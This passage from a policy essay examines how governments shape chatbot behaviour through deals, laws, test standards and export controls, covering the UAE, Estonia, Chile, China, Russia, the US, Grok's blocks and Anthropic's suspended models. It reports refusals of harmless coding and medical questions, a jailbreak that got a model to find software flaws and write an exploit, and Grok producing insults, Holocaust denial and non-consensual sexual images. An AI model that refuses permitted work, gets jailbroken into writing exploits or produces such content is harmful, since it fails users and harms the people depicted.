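The same people sit on several sides of this deal. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who chairs G42, is also the president's brother, the government's national security adviser and the head of the country's largest sovereign wealth fund. G42 backs MGX, the fund that bought shares in OpenAI, and Albergotti noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking a further $50 billion at the time. Under the agreement in OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the partners are also building a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE is investing in Stargate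 sites in the United States.

OpenAI would therefore risk a lot by refusing a clause about political tone. But the UAE also needs OpenAI. It has spent years developing its own Arabic models without reaching the frontier, and it would be very unlikely to abandon a gigawatt cluster because a chatbot gave balanced answers about the royal family. OpenAI was negotiating over behavior with people whose money it wanted, though there is no public evidence that their investment secured any particular behavior.

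Nine months later, OpenAI signed four more agreements in Abu Dhabi. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), a report from the state news agency, describes them in some detail:

- The state oil company, ADNOC, will use OpenAI's GPT models across its operations.
- The sovereign investor Mubadala will use AI to find investments and assess their risks.
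- The Abu Dhabi government will turn some of its regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that they can help officials check applications for permits and certificates.
- G42's subsidiary Inception42 will work with OpenAI for five years to promote AI in government, business and education.

Neither this report nor *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions a fine-tuned ChatGPT, a dialect or rules about content. The version that Albergotti described would fit naturally within the five-year agreement, but OpenAI may just as well have dropped the project or delivered it without an announcement. The state agency would have little reason to advertise a chatbot that follows the monarchy's line.

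In the permit project, which already runs on food imports, the government also wants the model to follow its position, in this case the food-import rules. But each assessment can be traced to a particular rule, and an official makes the final decision. An importer who thinks the model is wrong can at least argue about the rule. A general political line has no written rules to check against, so neither a civil servant nor an outsider can easily tell a faithful answer from a slanted one.

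### The Estonian student version

Estonia also negotiated over behavior, mainly how the model teaches. Its program, AI Leap, is a partnership between the state and private companies. The Innovator's *Estonia’s AI Leap* reports that the program reached agreements with OpenAI and Google for adapted versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, Google's chatbot. The ministry wanted a European alternative and opened negotiations with Mistral, a French developer, but found its product not yet suitable. Riin Saadjärv, the ministry's head of education technology, said the ministry would negotiate with any European supplier whose model met its criteria.

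In experiments in Turkey and the Netherlands, some pupils came to depend so heavily on a chatbot that they did worse after losing it than classmates who had never used one. The ministry therefore wanted a version of ChatGPT that asks the student a question where the ordinary version would supply the answer, and Estonian researchers worked on it with OpenAI's. If a 16-year-old asks why a chemical reaction gives off heat, the model might ask which bonds break and which ones form. Students disliked this at first, Saadjärv said, because they were used to quick answers.

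This changes how the model responds to requests for help, in a way that many of its users don't want. But it doesn't require the model to mislead anyone, and it fits easily into OpenAI's chain of command, where a school's instruction to withhold answers outranks a pupil's request for one. A system message could probably produce much of this behavior without fine-tuning. The curriculum could raise harder questions in history than in chemistry, though the published accounts describe no dispute about content.

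The agreements also bar OpenAI and Google from training their models on the students' data and require them to store it in agreed data centers. An Estonian official explains in GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that the country's general aim is to steer the use of AI in schools, because otherwise the market and private companies would.

OpenAI (2026) reports that the adapted ChatGPT had reached over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers by May 2026. OpenAI is studying its effect on learning with the University of Tartu and Stanford, and has promised to publish the findings. This seems a good deal for a country of about 1.3 million people. Estonia got a tutor that behaves the way it asked, and OpenAI got a research site and a national example to show other education ministers. OpenAI's education program has since expanded to countries as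 different as Greece, Kazakhstan and the UAE, and they may not all want a teaching method that suits Estonia.

Students may not use the adapted version. Emma Loore Sinitamm, who oversees technology at a school in Tallinn, told The Innovator that it was worse than ordinary ChatGPT at some things, such as making images, and that most students wanted to keep the programs they already had. The state can negotiate how its own version behaves, but students who just want the answer can still use a different chatbot.

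### The memorandum with Chile

Chile's agreement of November 17, 2026, is much more limited. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as non-binding, with no commitment to invest or buy anything. OpenAI and the science ministry will explore using AI for the ministry's paperwork, train civil servants and support start-ups. The American export program backs the deal. According to El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios y abre puerta a servicios* (2026), the first stage is free, but public bodies will have to pay if they develop specific projects.

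The Chilean newspaper El Mercurio obtained the three-page agreement between OpenAI and Chile's science ministry, and GDA published the newspaper's account as *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026). The two sides will consider ChatGPT Work, ChatGPT Edu, the coding tool Codex and products for health and cybersecurity. OpenAI's representatives will attend monthly working meetings with the ministry. Later contracts will settle how OpenAI handles data. El Mercurio reports nothing about how the models should behave, including their language, tone or treatment of contested subjects.

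The debate in Chile has been about data and dependence. A deputy, Gael Yeomans, demanded to know whether OpenAI would have access to Chileans' data and why. The memorandum gives it no access to state databases, but in Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026) the researcher Claudia López warns that later contracts could concentrate citizens' information with one supplier. The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates asked whether Chile wants to depend on a company he considers so unethical. These worries are reasonable, but nobody in these accounts asks how the model would describe a subject like the Pinochet dictatorship to a civil servant drafting a speech.

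If a later contract also leaves the subject out, Chilean officials will get OpenAI's own specification, with whatever instructions their ministry adds. That could be a good outcome, since the default is to describe the main views fairly, but Chile would have accepted it without discussion. The country does care about the question elsewhere. IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026) gives cultural bias in existing systems as one reason for building Latam-GPT, an open-source regional model that Chile coordinates. Officials might also be able to use that model to bargain with OpenAI.

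| Deal | What the country offers | What the developer offers | Is model behavior part of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government version, reported February 2026 | Capital, energy, a regional market | A fine-tuned ChatGPT | Yes: dialect and perhaps content restrictions; according to one person, the UAE also hopes for a political line |
| Abu Dhabi agreements, November 2026 | State bodies and large companies as customers | GPT models that run in Emirati data centers, and engineering help | Only for particular tasks, such as applying import rules |
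| Estonian schools | A national test site, researchers, rival suppliers | Adapted versions of ChatGPT and Gemini | Yes: teaching method and curriculum |
| Chile, November 2026 | A way into public administration | Training, mentoring and tools to try out | Not in the reported text |
| Singapore, May 2026 | A hub for applied AI | More than S$300 million and a lab | Not among the stated aims, which are innovation, talent and access |

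### Sovereignty products and dependence

Developers and cloud companies often sell arrangements like these as sovereignty. Meinhardt and colleagues examined the main offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and found that they give countries more control over some things. For example, citizens' records can stay in the country, and local developers can get computing power they previously had to wait for. But they also found that the offers often change how countries depend on these companies without ending that dependence.

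Most of it, however, is control over data and machines. Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, so that it can't read what they store. In France, a company controlled by Thales runs a cloud on Google's technology, an arrangement meant to keep American authorities from demanding the data. Some government clouds have no connection to the supplier's global network. None of these measures determines what a model says about a border. But the developer can't remotely change a model on a disconnected system, so the operator can keep the model's present behavior for as long as it's willing to go without updates.

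OpenAI's offer gives governments more influence over behavior, because OpenAI will adapt a model to a country's language, culture and needs. But Meinhardt and colleagues stress that governments can't inspect or modify the underlying systems. If a ministry finds that its version handles a subject badly, it has to ask OpenAI to fix it, and it may not be able to tell whether the national changes or the original model caused the problem. Nvidia gives countries the most control over the model. It offers open-weight models that a country can retrain as it likes, along with the tools to do so, but switching to another company's chips would then be expensive.

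The study relies on public information about a handful of companies' best-known products, so an unpublished contract might give some government more than that information suggests. Rearranging dependence can also be worthwhile. Estonia still depends on foreign developers, but it uses two and remains open to a third, which is much safer than relying on one. The Stanford researchers recommend roughly this approach, along with open-source models, to keep options open without losing access to the best systems.

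A negotiated version can work against that aim. Once a school system has fitted its curriculum to one chatbot and trained thousands of teachers to use it, switching to a competitor means redoing much of that work. A better adaptation therefore makes it harder for the government to leave, which weakens the threat that helped it get the adaptation.

### Will models be harder to control than social media?

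Albergotti expects governments to find AI models much harder to control than social media. A model's answers vary, so a restriction that works in one conversation may fail in the next. Users can also jailbreak a model by wording requests to get around its restrictions. Open-weight models are becoming small enough to run on a phone, where no company can filter them. Opposition groups could pass around versions fine-tuned to question an authoritarian ruler.

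Another reason, which Albergotti doesn't give, is that chatbot conversations are private. Posts on social media are mostly public, so a censor can find one and order the company to take it down. But to learn what a chatbot is telling people, the censor has to test it or obtain the company's records.

These arguments are convincing if control means stopping a determined person from getting a forbidden answer, but much weaker if it means influencing what most people read. To change what people read about a war on social media, a government had to deal with millions of authors. A chatbot serves millions of readers from one set of weights, so a single round of post-training can change its answers to all of them. When a platform deletes a post, the author notices and may complain, but when training leads a model to leave something out, there is no author to notice.

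The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* argues that generated text reaches every part of society, so even small changes to cultural narratives can have lasting effects. The article offers no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. An official who uses the Emirati version for every memo will pick up its emphases, and so will the people who read the memos.

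Albergotti also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to find plenty of business among people who want AI to make them more productive, not to answer politically sensitive questions. This counts against the prediction, because such people have no reason to jailbreak a chatbot or download a dissident's version of one. The Estonian students who preferred ordinary ChatGPT could see at once what they were missing in the school version, but readers can't easily tell a slanted summary of foreign policy from any other summary.

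A government in the UAE's position is limited because it can't make the changes without OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI's fine-tuning applies to one model at a time, so the company probably has to repeat much of the work whenever it releases a new one. It can refuse at each release, though that is also when the government can again remind the company of what the government has invested.

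## National laws on what a model may say

OpenAI's legal-compliance exception doesn't distinguish between kinds of law. But governments have at least four legal instruments for changing what a chatbot tells people, and some affect the model much more deeply than others.

| Instrument | Case | When the government acts | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain output | French law makes Holocaust denial a crime, and Paris prosecutors took up an answer by the chatbot Grok in November 2025 | After the answer appears | Prevent such answers, by whatever method it likes |
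| Duty to reflect certain values | China requires chatbots to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" | For as long as the service runs | Train and test the model for those values |
| Approval before release | China's internet regulator must put a public chatbot on file | Before launch | Pass an assessment and wait |
| Blocking | Indonesia cut off Grok in January 2026 | After release | Offer a fix or lose the users |

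A duty demands more of the developer than a ban, because the developer has to train the model toward some outputs as well as away from others. Blocking demands the least, because it requires the cooperation of internet providers rather than the developer.

### China's rules, from the regulation to the test question

China uses all four instruments. Seven central government departments issued its basic text, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in July 2023, and it took effect that August. The Measures apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including from abroad. They exempt research and any use that doesn't involve a service to the mainland public, so they don't cover a Chinese company that serves only users abroad.

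Article 4 requires services to uphold the Core Socialist Values, twelve values that the Communist Party promotes, including patriotism and harmony as well as democracy and freedom. It bars services from producing content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, undermines national unity, or is "fake and harmful". It also bans discrimination and infringement of privacy, and most democracies would want those bans too.

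The provider is legally responsible as the producer of whatever the model writes, which weakens the defense that a user asked for it. When a provider discovers illegal content, it must stop generating it, remove it, report it to the authorities and correct the model through further training, so a filter alone would not be enough.

Services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's overview of the Chinese rules, traces this duty, which predates ChatGPT, to the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next short video. Companies wait for the filing to go through before they launch.

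By October 31, 2026, the regulator had put 1,245 services on file, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had registered with a local office, an easier process open to those that only call a model already on file. Every application must display the name and number of the model it uses. A Chinese user can therefore find out which model is answering, while OpenAI's Spec lets an application developer keep that secret.

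The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) explains how to measure whether a model upholds socialist values, which the regulation doesn't. This national standard, numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, not mandatory, but its stated purpose includes supporting filing and registration. Alibaba's and Huawei's cloud divisions, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft it.

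The standard sorts the dangers into 31 types. Eight concern socialist values, nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial violations, individual rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The provider builds three banks of test questions, which it should update at least monthly.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Sample for the test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
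| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | At least 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

With samples of 300, a model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and may refuse at most 15 of the permitted ones. The 90% requirement is in the body of the standard, but the two refusal rates appear only in an appendix of reference methods. On refusals, the body requires only that a model refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others.

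The third question bank is used to penalize models that avoid trouble by refusing to answer. It must include at least 20 questions on each of several subjects, among them China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". Suppose a student in Shanghai asks what caused the famine of 1959 to 1961. If that question is in the bank, the model can't routinely refuse to answer it, but it also can't give an answer that an assessor would consider harmful to the nation's image. The easiest way to satisfy both demands is to give the official account, so the standard's limit on refusals doesn't necessarily make the model more candid.

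The test's obvious weakness is that the provider writes its own questions. A company could fill the third bank with uncontroversial ones, such as the heights of mountains. Regulators and outside assessors can also use the standard, presumably with harder questions. CSET, the Georgetown University center that published the English translation, also questions how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

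The standard also bars providers from collecting training data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy", and requires them to combine foreign data with domestic data in reasonable proportion. Providers should keep a library of at least 10,000 banned or suspicious keywords and update it weekly. Users who repeatedly enter prohibited content can lose access. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the regulator dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million items of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

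These rules legally apply only in mainland China, but they may still affect how a model behaves elsewhere, depending on where the developer puts the restriction. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) points out that a restriction in the software around a model binds only the provider's own service, while a restriction in the weights is present in every copy. China's standard encourages developers to put restrictions in the weights because it defines model-generated content as the model's output before any other processing. Read literally, this means a provider can't pass the 90% test by adding a filter. A Chinese developer could train a separate version for export, but that costs money, and someone who downloads an open-weight model in Brazil may well get refusals that the developer trained into it for an examination in Beijing.

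### Apple and the licensed local model

A foreign company that doesn't want to train a model for this examination can stay out of China, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their chatbots. If it serves Chinese users from abroad without complying, Article 20 of the Interim Measures allows the authorities to take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. Apple had more to lose because its iPhones compete in China with phones from Huawei and others that already offer AI features, so it chose to serve Chinese users through a local company's model.

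Apple announced Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in June 2024 and launched it in the United States that October. In February 2025, Alibaba's chairman confirmed that the company's Qwen model would power the features in China. According to The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*, Qwen needs a real-time filtering layer to satisfy the Chinese regulator, whose evaluation covers sensitive political and social questions. The features briefly reached Chinese users before Apple had permission.

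Apple received permission in stages. On July 15, 2026, the regulator published its first list of approved AI services for smartphones. The seven entries included Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). An unnamed source cited in MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Cleared to Launch in China* (2026) expected models from Baidu as well as Alibaba. Apple still needed a permit from the industry ministry to put Alibaba's models on its phones, and had received it by mid-October. A headline on the page for Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) indicates that the filing expanded in November to include tablets and laptops.

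In early November 2026, just over two years after the American launch, developers in China began testing Apple Intelligence, as Euronews' *Apple begins AI trial in China, powered by Alibaba* (2026) reports. Apple planned the full release for December, as part of iOS 27.3. Chinese users will get a more limited version than Americans. Hüber's *Qwen-Chatbot* describes a selection of earlier features, such as notification summaries and tools for rewriting text, without the new version of Siri. ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) adds that text generation will be limited and that the Chinese government must approve continuing updates to the models.

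That last condition gives the host government continuing influence over the model, whereas a single examination before launch would have given it only one chance to object. The national standard requires similar upkeep for models that run on a device such as a phone. The phone must check the model's output against a keyword library, receive new keywords whenever it goes online, and keep safety logs that it can upload. A user who turns off the connection could delay the updates, but the keywords already on the phone would still apply.

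Apple's own models stay the same in the rest of the world, which separates countries about as cleanly as a company can, but the division doesn't follow the border exactly. According to *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (闫, 2026), the Qwen feature is for people who bought their iPhone in China, or whose location and Apple account are both set to China. A student who buys a phone in Shanghai could therefore still use Qwen in Toronto, while an American tourist in Shanghai with an American phone and account would not be offered it. Users can also leave the feature off.

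Apple has in effect handed over the behavioral specification along with the model. It can decide which buttons call Qwen and how much text Qwen may write, but what Qwen says about the famine is a matter for Alibaba and the regulator. This spares Apple from training a model to give the official account. It doesn't help the user much, who sees Apple's name on the phone and may assume that Apple stands behind the answer. (China's rule on displaying the model's name does help here, if Apple puts it somewhere people look.)

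Samsung may end up in a similar position. Merits & Tree's digest lists a plan to put MiniCPM, a small model from the Chinese developer ModelBest, on several of Samsung's flagship phones.

### Values as a condition of purchase

Russia's government came close to making a much broader demand on foreign models with a March 2026 proposal that would have restricted ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to protect "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security* (2026) connects the proposal to Russian military writing that has treated the formation of values as a battlefield since at least 2014.

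The law that the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, passed on July 8, 2026, is milder. *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a note by the law firm Denuo, describes it as a framework that mainly offers developers incentives and was adopted after a presidential council of legal experts criticized the original draft. The law took effect on September 1, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Russia's AI Integration in Criminal Justice*.

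The law creates two privileged classes of large model. A "sovereign" model must be wholly Russian in its development and components, while a "national" one may contain foreign components (Meduza, *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI*, 2026). Both must keep their servers and data in Russia. They must also pass an assessment of their compliance with Russian law and traditional values, according to Lidings' *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko has insisted that models must fully conform to those values (Interfax, 2026).

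A developer whose model passes the values test becomes eligible for state support. The government may also reserve certain uses for such models, chiefly in state information systems. The test is therefore an entry requirement for part of the market and does not, so far, apply to every chatbot a Russian might use. It would not oblige OpenAI to change anything. It may affect foreign open-weight models more directly, since a Russian company could use one as the foreign component of a "national" model and retrain its own copy until it passes, without changing the original developer's weights.

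The United States also sets conditions on the values of the models its government buys. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means that developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

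The Office of Management and Budget, which supervises the agencies, turned the order into purchasing rules in a December 2025 memorandum. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures. At a minimum, they must obtain a vendor's acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad output. They can ask for more, such as system prompts and bias test results. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, proposed a contract clause that would also stop a vendor's system from refusing work because of the vendor's discretionary policies. A federal customer's instructions would then take priority over much of the vendor's behavioral specification.

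The American order isn't neutral about what counts as ideology, though its principles sound much like OpenAI's objectivity default and should require little change from a company that already follows it. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of a dogma, and includes concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias under that heading. Suppose an official asks a model why two groups of applicants have different rates of mortgage approval. A vendor that wants to keep the contract has a reason to play down bias as a possible explanation, even though under the truth-seeking principle the model should discuss it if the evidence supports it.

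Unlike the Chinese system, the American rules set no bank of forbidden questions and no required refusal rate. A vendor can meet much of the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt or specification. If it fails, it loses a contract and may have to pay for the system's removal, but it can still sell to everyone else. The order advises hesitation about regulating models in the private market, and the First Amendment would probably stop Congress from imposing the same rule on ordinary users' chatbots. The Federal Trade Commission may test that limit, since Merits & Tree's digest for July 2026 lists a draft policy statement from the commission on manipulating the output of AI systems.

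As written, the purchasing rules cover only what federal agencies buy, not the versions that American companies sell abroad. OpenAI could supply a neutral model to the Department of Agriculture and a version that follows a political line to a ministry in Abu Dhabi without breaching either principle in its American contract.

Because the federal government is such a large buyer, its rules could still indirectly change the models people use in other countries. A developer could comply by changing only the system message for federal customers, which wouldn't affect anyone else. But if it retrains the model that everyone uses, because maintaining a separate one is expensive, a teacher in Nairobi gets a model shaped by an American dispute about diversity. The order doesn't require retraining the shared model, and no published evidence establishes that a developer has done so.

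### Grok in Turkey, Indonesia, Malaysia and France

Most clear cases of governments acting against a foreign chatbot over its output involve Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. One reason is that Grok answers people in public, where prosecutors can read what it writes.

In July 2025, Grok responded to Turkish users with vulgar insults to President Erdoğan, his late mother and Atatürk, the republic's founder. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey. At prosecutors' request, an Ankara court ordered a block on the content, and the authorities restricted access to about 50 posts. Grok itself remained available in Turkey. The court treated its answers as it would have treated insulting posts by a person, blocking them individually and only within the country.

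xAI's changes to Grok that week applied everywhere. The company removed a system prompt instruction that had encouraged politically incorrect claims, and it later blamed the behavior on faulty instructions in the software around the model, not on the model itself. The Turkish court deserves little credit for the changes, because Grok had also been praising Hitler in English and xAI was facing an outcry at home.

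Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later. Around the new year, users of X had been asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and it had done so on a very large scale. Both countries objected to sexual images of real people who had not consented, some of them children. This objection did not depend on a view of what values a chatbot should have.

X announced its response on January 14. It stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing, such as bikinis, for all users in all countries. It also blocked the generation of images of real people in such clothing, but only in places where that is illegal. Malaysia lifted its block on January 23, and Indonesia followed on February 1 on condition that X keep to its commitments.

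It's hard to say how much the two blocks contributed. Regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations by the time X acted, and advertisers were watching. But the blocks were quick and easy to impose, and the two governments could offer to lift them in return for changes. A country too small to negotiate its own version of a model can still block it until the company fixes a specific fault. This works best when many other countries object to the same thing. If Indonesia had blocked Grok for criticizing its president, X would have had much less reason to change anything outside Indonesia.

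A French law of 1990 makes it an offense to contest crimes against humanity. In November 2025, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X, and in February 2026 they searched the company's Paris offices. X denied wrongdoing and called the investigation political.

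Grok later posted that the claim was wrong and cited the historical evidence. This doesn't show that anyone corrected the model, since Grok may have been responding to users who challenged it. xAI could comply with French law by hiding such answers from readers in France and leaving them up in the United States, where denial is legal, but that would be a strange way to treat a factual error. The sensible fix is to train the model to get the history right, in which case the French ban would also improve the answers people read in the United States.

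## The exporting government's power over the model

A ministry that licenses an American model signs a contract with a company that can deliver only what American law allows. The US government therefore has power over the arrangement, although it is not a party to the contract and owes the ministry nothing. It can use that power in two ways, and it used both in June 2026. It can limit who gets the model through export controls, which require a company to get an export license before it sends certain technology abroad or shares it with foreigners. It can also press the developer to change how the model behaves, because it regulates the developer, buys from it and can cut off its foreign customers.

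### The June 2026 restrictions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable is meant for general use and has strong safeguards. Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. Its other models stayed available.

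The government was worried about a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic found that much weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Four members of Congress from both parties then asked Lutnick what standard the department had applied and whether it had tested other models against that standard. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), says the directive appears to be an "is informed" notice, which the department can use to tell a single company that it needs a license without first writing a general rule.

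The US did not exempt its allies. The EU secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, then lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). According to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, the British government spent the weekend lobbying for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* says the cutoff reportedly extended to the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government. The institute had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards only weeks before.

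The restrictions ended in stages. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. The list had more than 100 organizations, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On June 30, he withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic restored Mythos only to American organizations that the government had approved, even though no export control now applied to it, and said it was coordinating with the government on international partners. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the British institute did not get to test that model before release, although comparable American organizations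 did. Anthropic gave no public reason. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release at around the same time, so the decision on Mythos 5.1 may not reflect a general policy.

OpenAI had planned an open release of GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it announced in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) a preview for a small group of partners, at the American government's request. Chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the government would approve access customer by customer, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *OpenAI déploie son nouveau modèle sous tutelle du gouvernement américain* (2026), an AFP report. The first partners were all based in the United States. After further government tests, OpenAI widened the preview globally and released the models to the public on July 9.

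A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI permission to proceed. A White House official denied it, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The denial is formally correct, because Trump's executive order of June 2 set up only a voluntary review of new models and barred mandatory licensing. But a foreign customer who wanted GPT-5.6 in the last days of June still had to wait. In one respect the informal request is worse for a host government than the directive against Anthropic, because there is no order to read or challenge in court.

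### Is control over access separate from control over behavior?

Export controls arguably do not affect a model's responses. They determine who may use the model, and the developer still writes the behavioral specification. When GPT-5.6 finally reached users in Paris, nobody suggested that the US government had altered the model's responses.

Fable 5, however, returned with different refusals. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests, while "working closely with the government". In over 99% of cases, the classifier stops the technique that Amazon reported. It also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers instead. Anthropic made this change for all users. A programmer in Jakarta fixing a payment system may now get a refusal that came out of negotiations in Washington in which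 Indonesia had no part.

This case supports only limited conclusions. The classifier is a filter around the model, so the weights may be unchanged. Anthropic already chose to block many harmless requests to be sure of catching the dangerous ones, and might have closed this gap without a directive. Most host governments don't want a chatbot to help hackers either. No published account mentions an American request about politics, history or borders.

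Still, the home government withheld access, the developer changed what its product refuses, and access returned. This refutes the claim that the two kinds of control are separate. The same pressure could work on another subject, though the legal basis would be much weaker. The regulation that the members of Congress cite concerns military intelligence uses, and a demand about political opinions would probably conflict with the First Amendment. But a government doesn't need a legal basis to make an informal request. A company can resist such a request, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly did when asked to pull Fable voluntarily, but the government may then issue a directive, as it did in that case.

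Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models as well as Mythos and Fable, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). He reserved the right to reimpose them if the company breaks its commitments or circumstances change. Anthropic has separately promised designated government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so they can test both before broad release. American officials can therefore object to a refusal rule, or to the lack of one, before most foreign customers have seen the model.

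Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He presumably meant security, but a foreign buyer would worry that the model's alignment target includes the interests of the developer's home government.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defense think tank RUSI, gives a reason to expect more of this pressure. Without a shared standard for access and security, each company negotiates with Washington alone, and governments can more easily shape what it sells. A company that the Pentagon has just blacklisted has little leverage to refuse. Anthropic seems to agree, at least in part, that a shared standard is the remedy, since it wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Such rules would make the pressure more predictable for foreign buyers, though the United States would still set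 them.

### Accept the next version or lose the service

Suppose Ghana's health ministry runs an advice line for nurses on an American model. It has tested the model on local diseases and drug shortages and is satisfied. The developer then retires that version and replaces it with one that refuses many questions about pathogens, because the developer and the American government have agreed on stricter biology safeguards. The ministry can accept the new version or close the line while it looks for another supplier.

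The ministry will probably accept the change, and it may be right to, since losing the line would harm more patients than some extra refusals. But the same reasoning applies to each later update. Because each change does less harm than leaving would, after several years the ministry could be using a model whose rules it would have rejected at the outset, even if nobody intended this. The ministry may not even notice a gradual change in what the model refuses, whereas a sudden cutoff would make its dependence obvious.

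Developers also change their models for their own reasons, but a ministry can bargain with them because they want to keep their customers. The home government isn't bound by the contract and may care much less whether Ghanaian nurses are satisfied. A clause guaranteeing notice of changes would have been of little use on June 12, when the directive took effect immediately. Researchers at the University of Surrey therefore recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would also need a term about the model's behavior, or the home government could honor it by supplying a model that refuses half of what the nurses ask.

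A developer can promise to challenge an order in court. RUSI points out that Microsoft has publicly made that commitment for any government order to suspend its services in Europe. Anthropic obeyed the June directive the day it arrived, while calling it a misunderstanding. Suing might not have helped its customers, because they would still have been without Fable during the case unless a court suspended the order.

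Host governments can also threaten to stop buying from foreign AI companies. President Macron warned that France would not buy these companies' models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch", as DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports. The threat depends on having another supplier, which is one reason to develop national models. If France moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, the specification would change, but the supplier would still be under the US government.

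### The Pentagon's argument about who sets the limits

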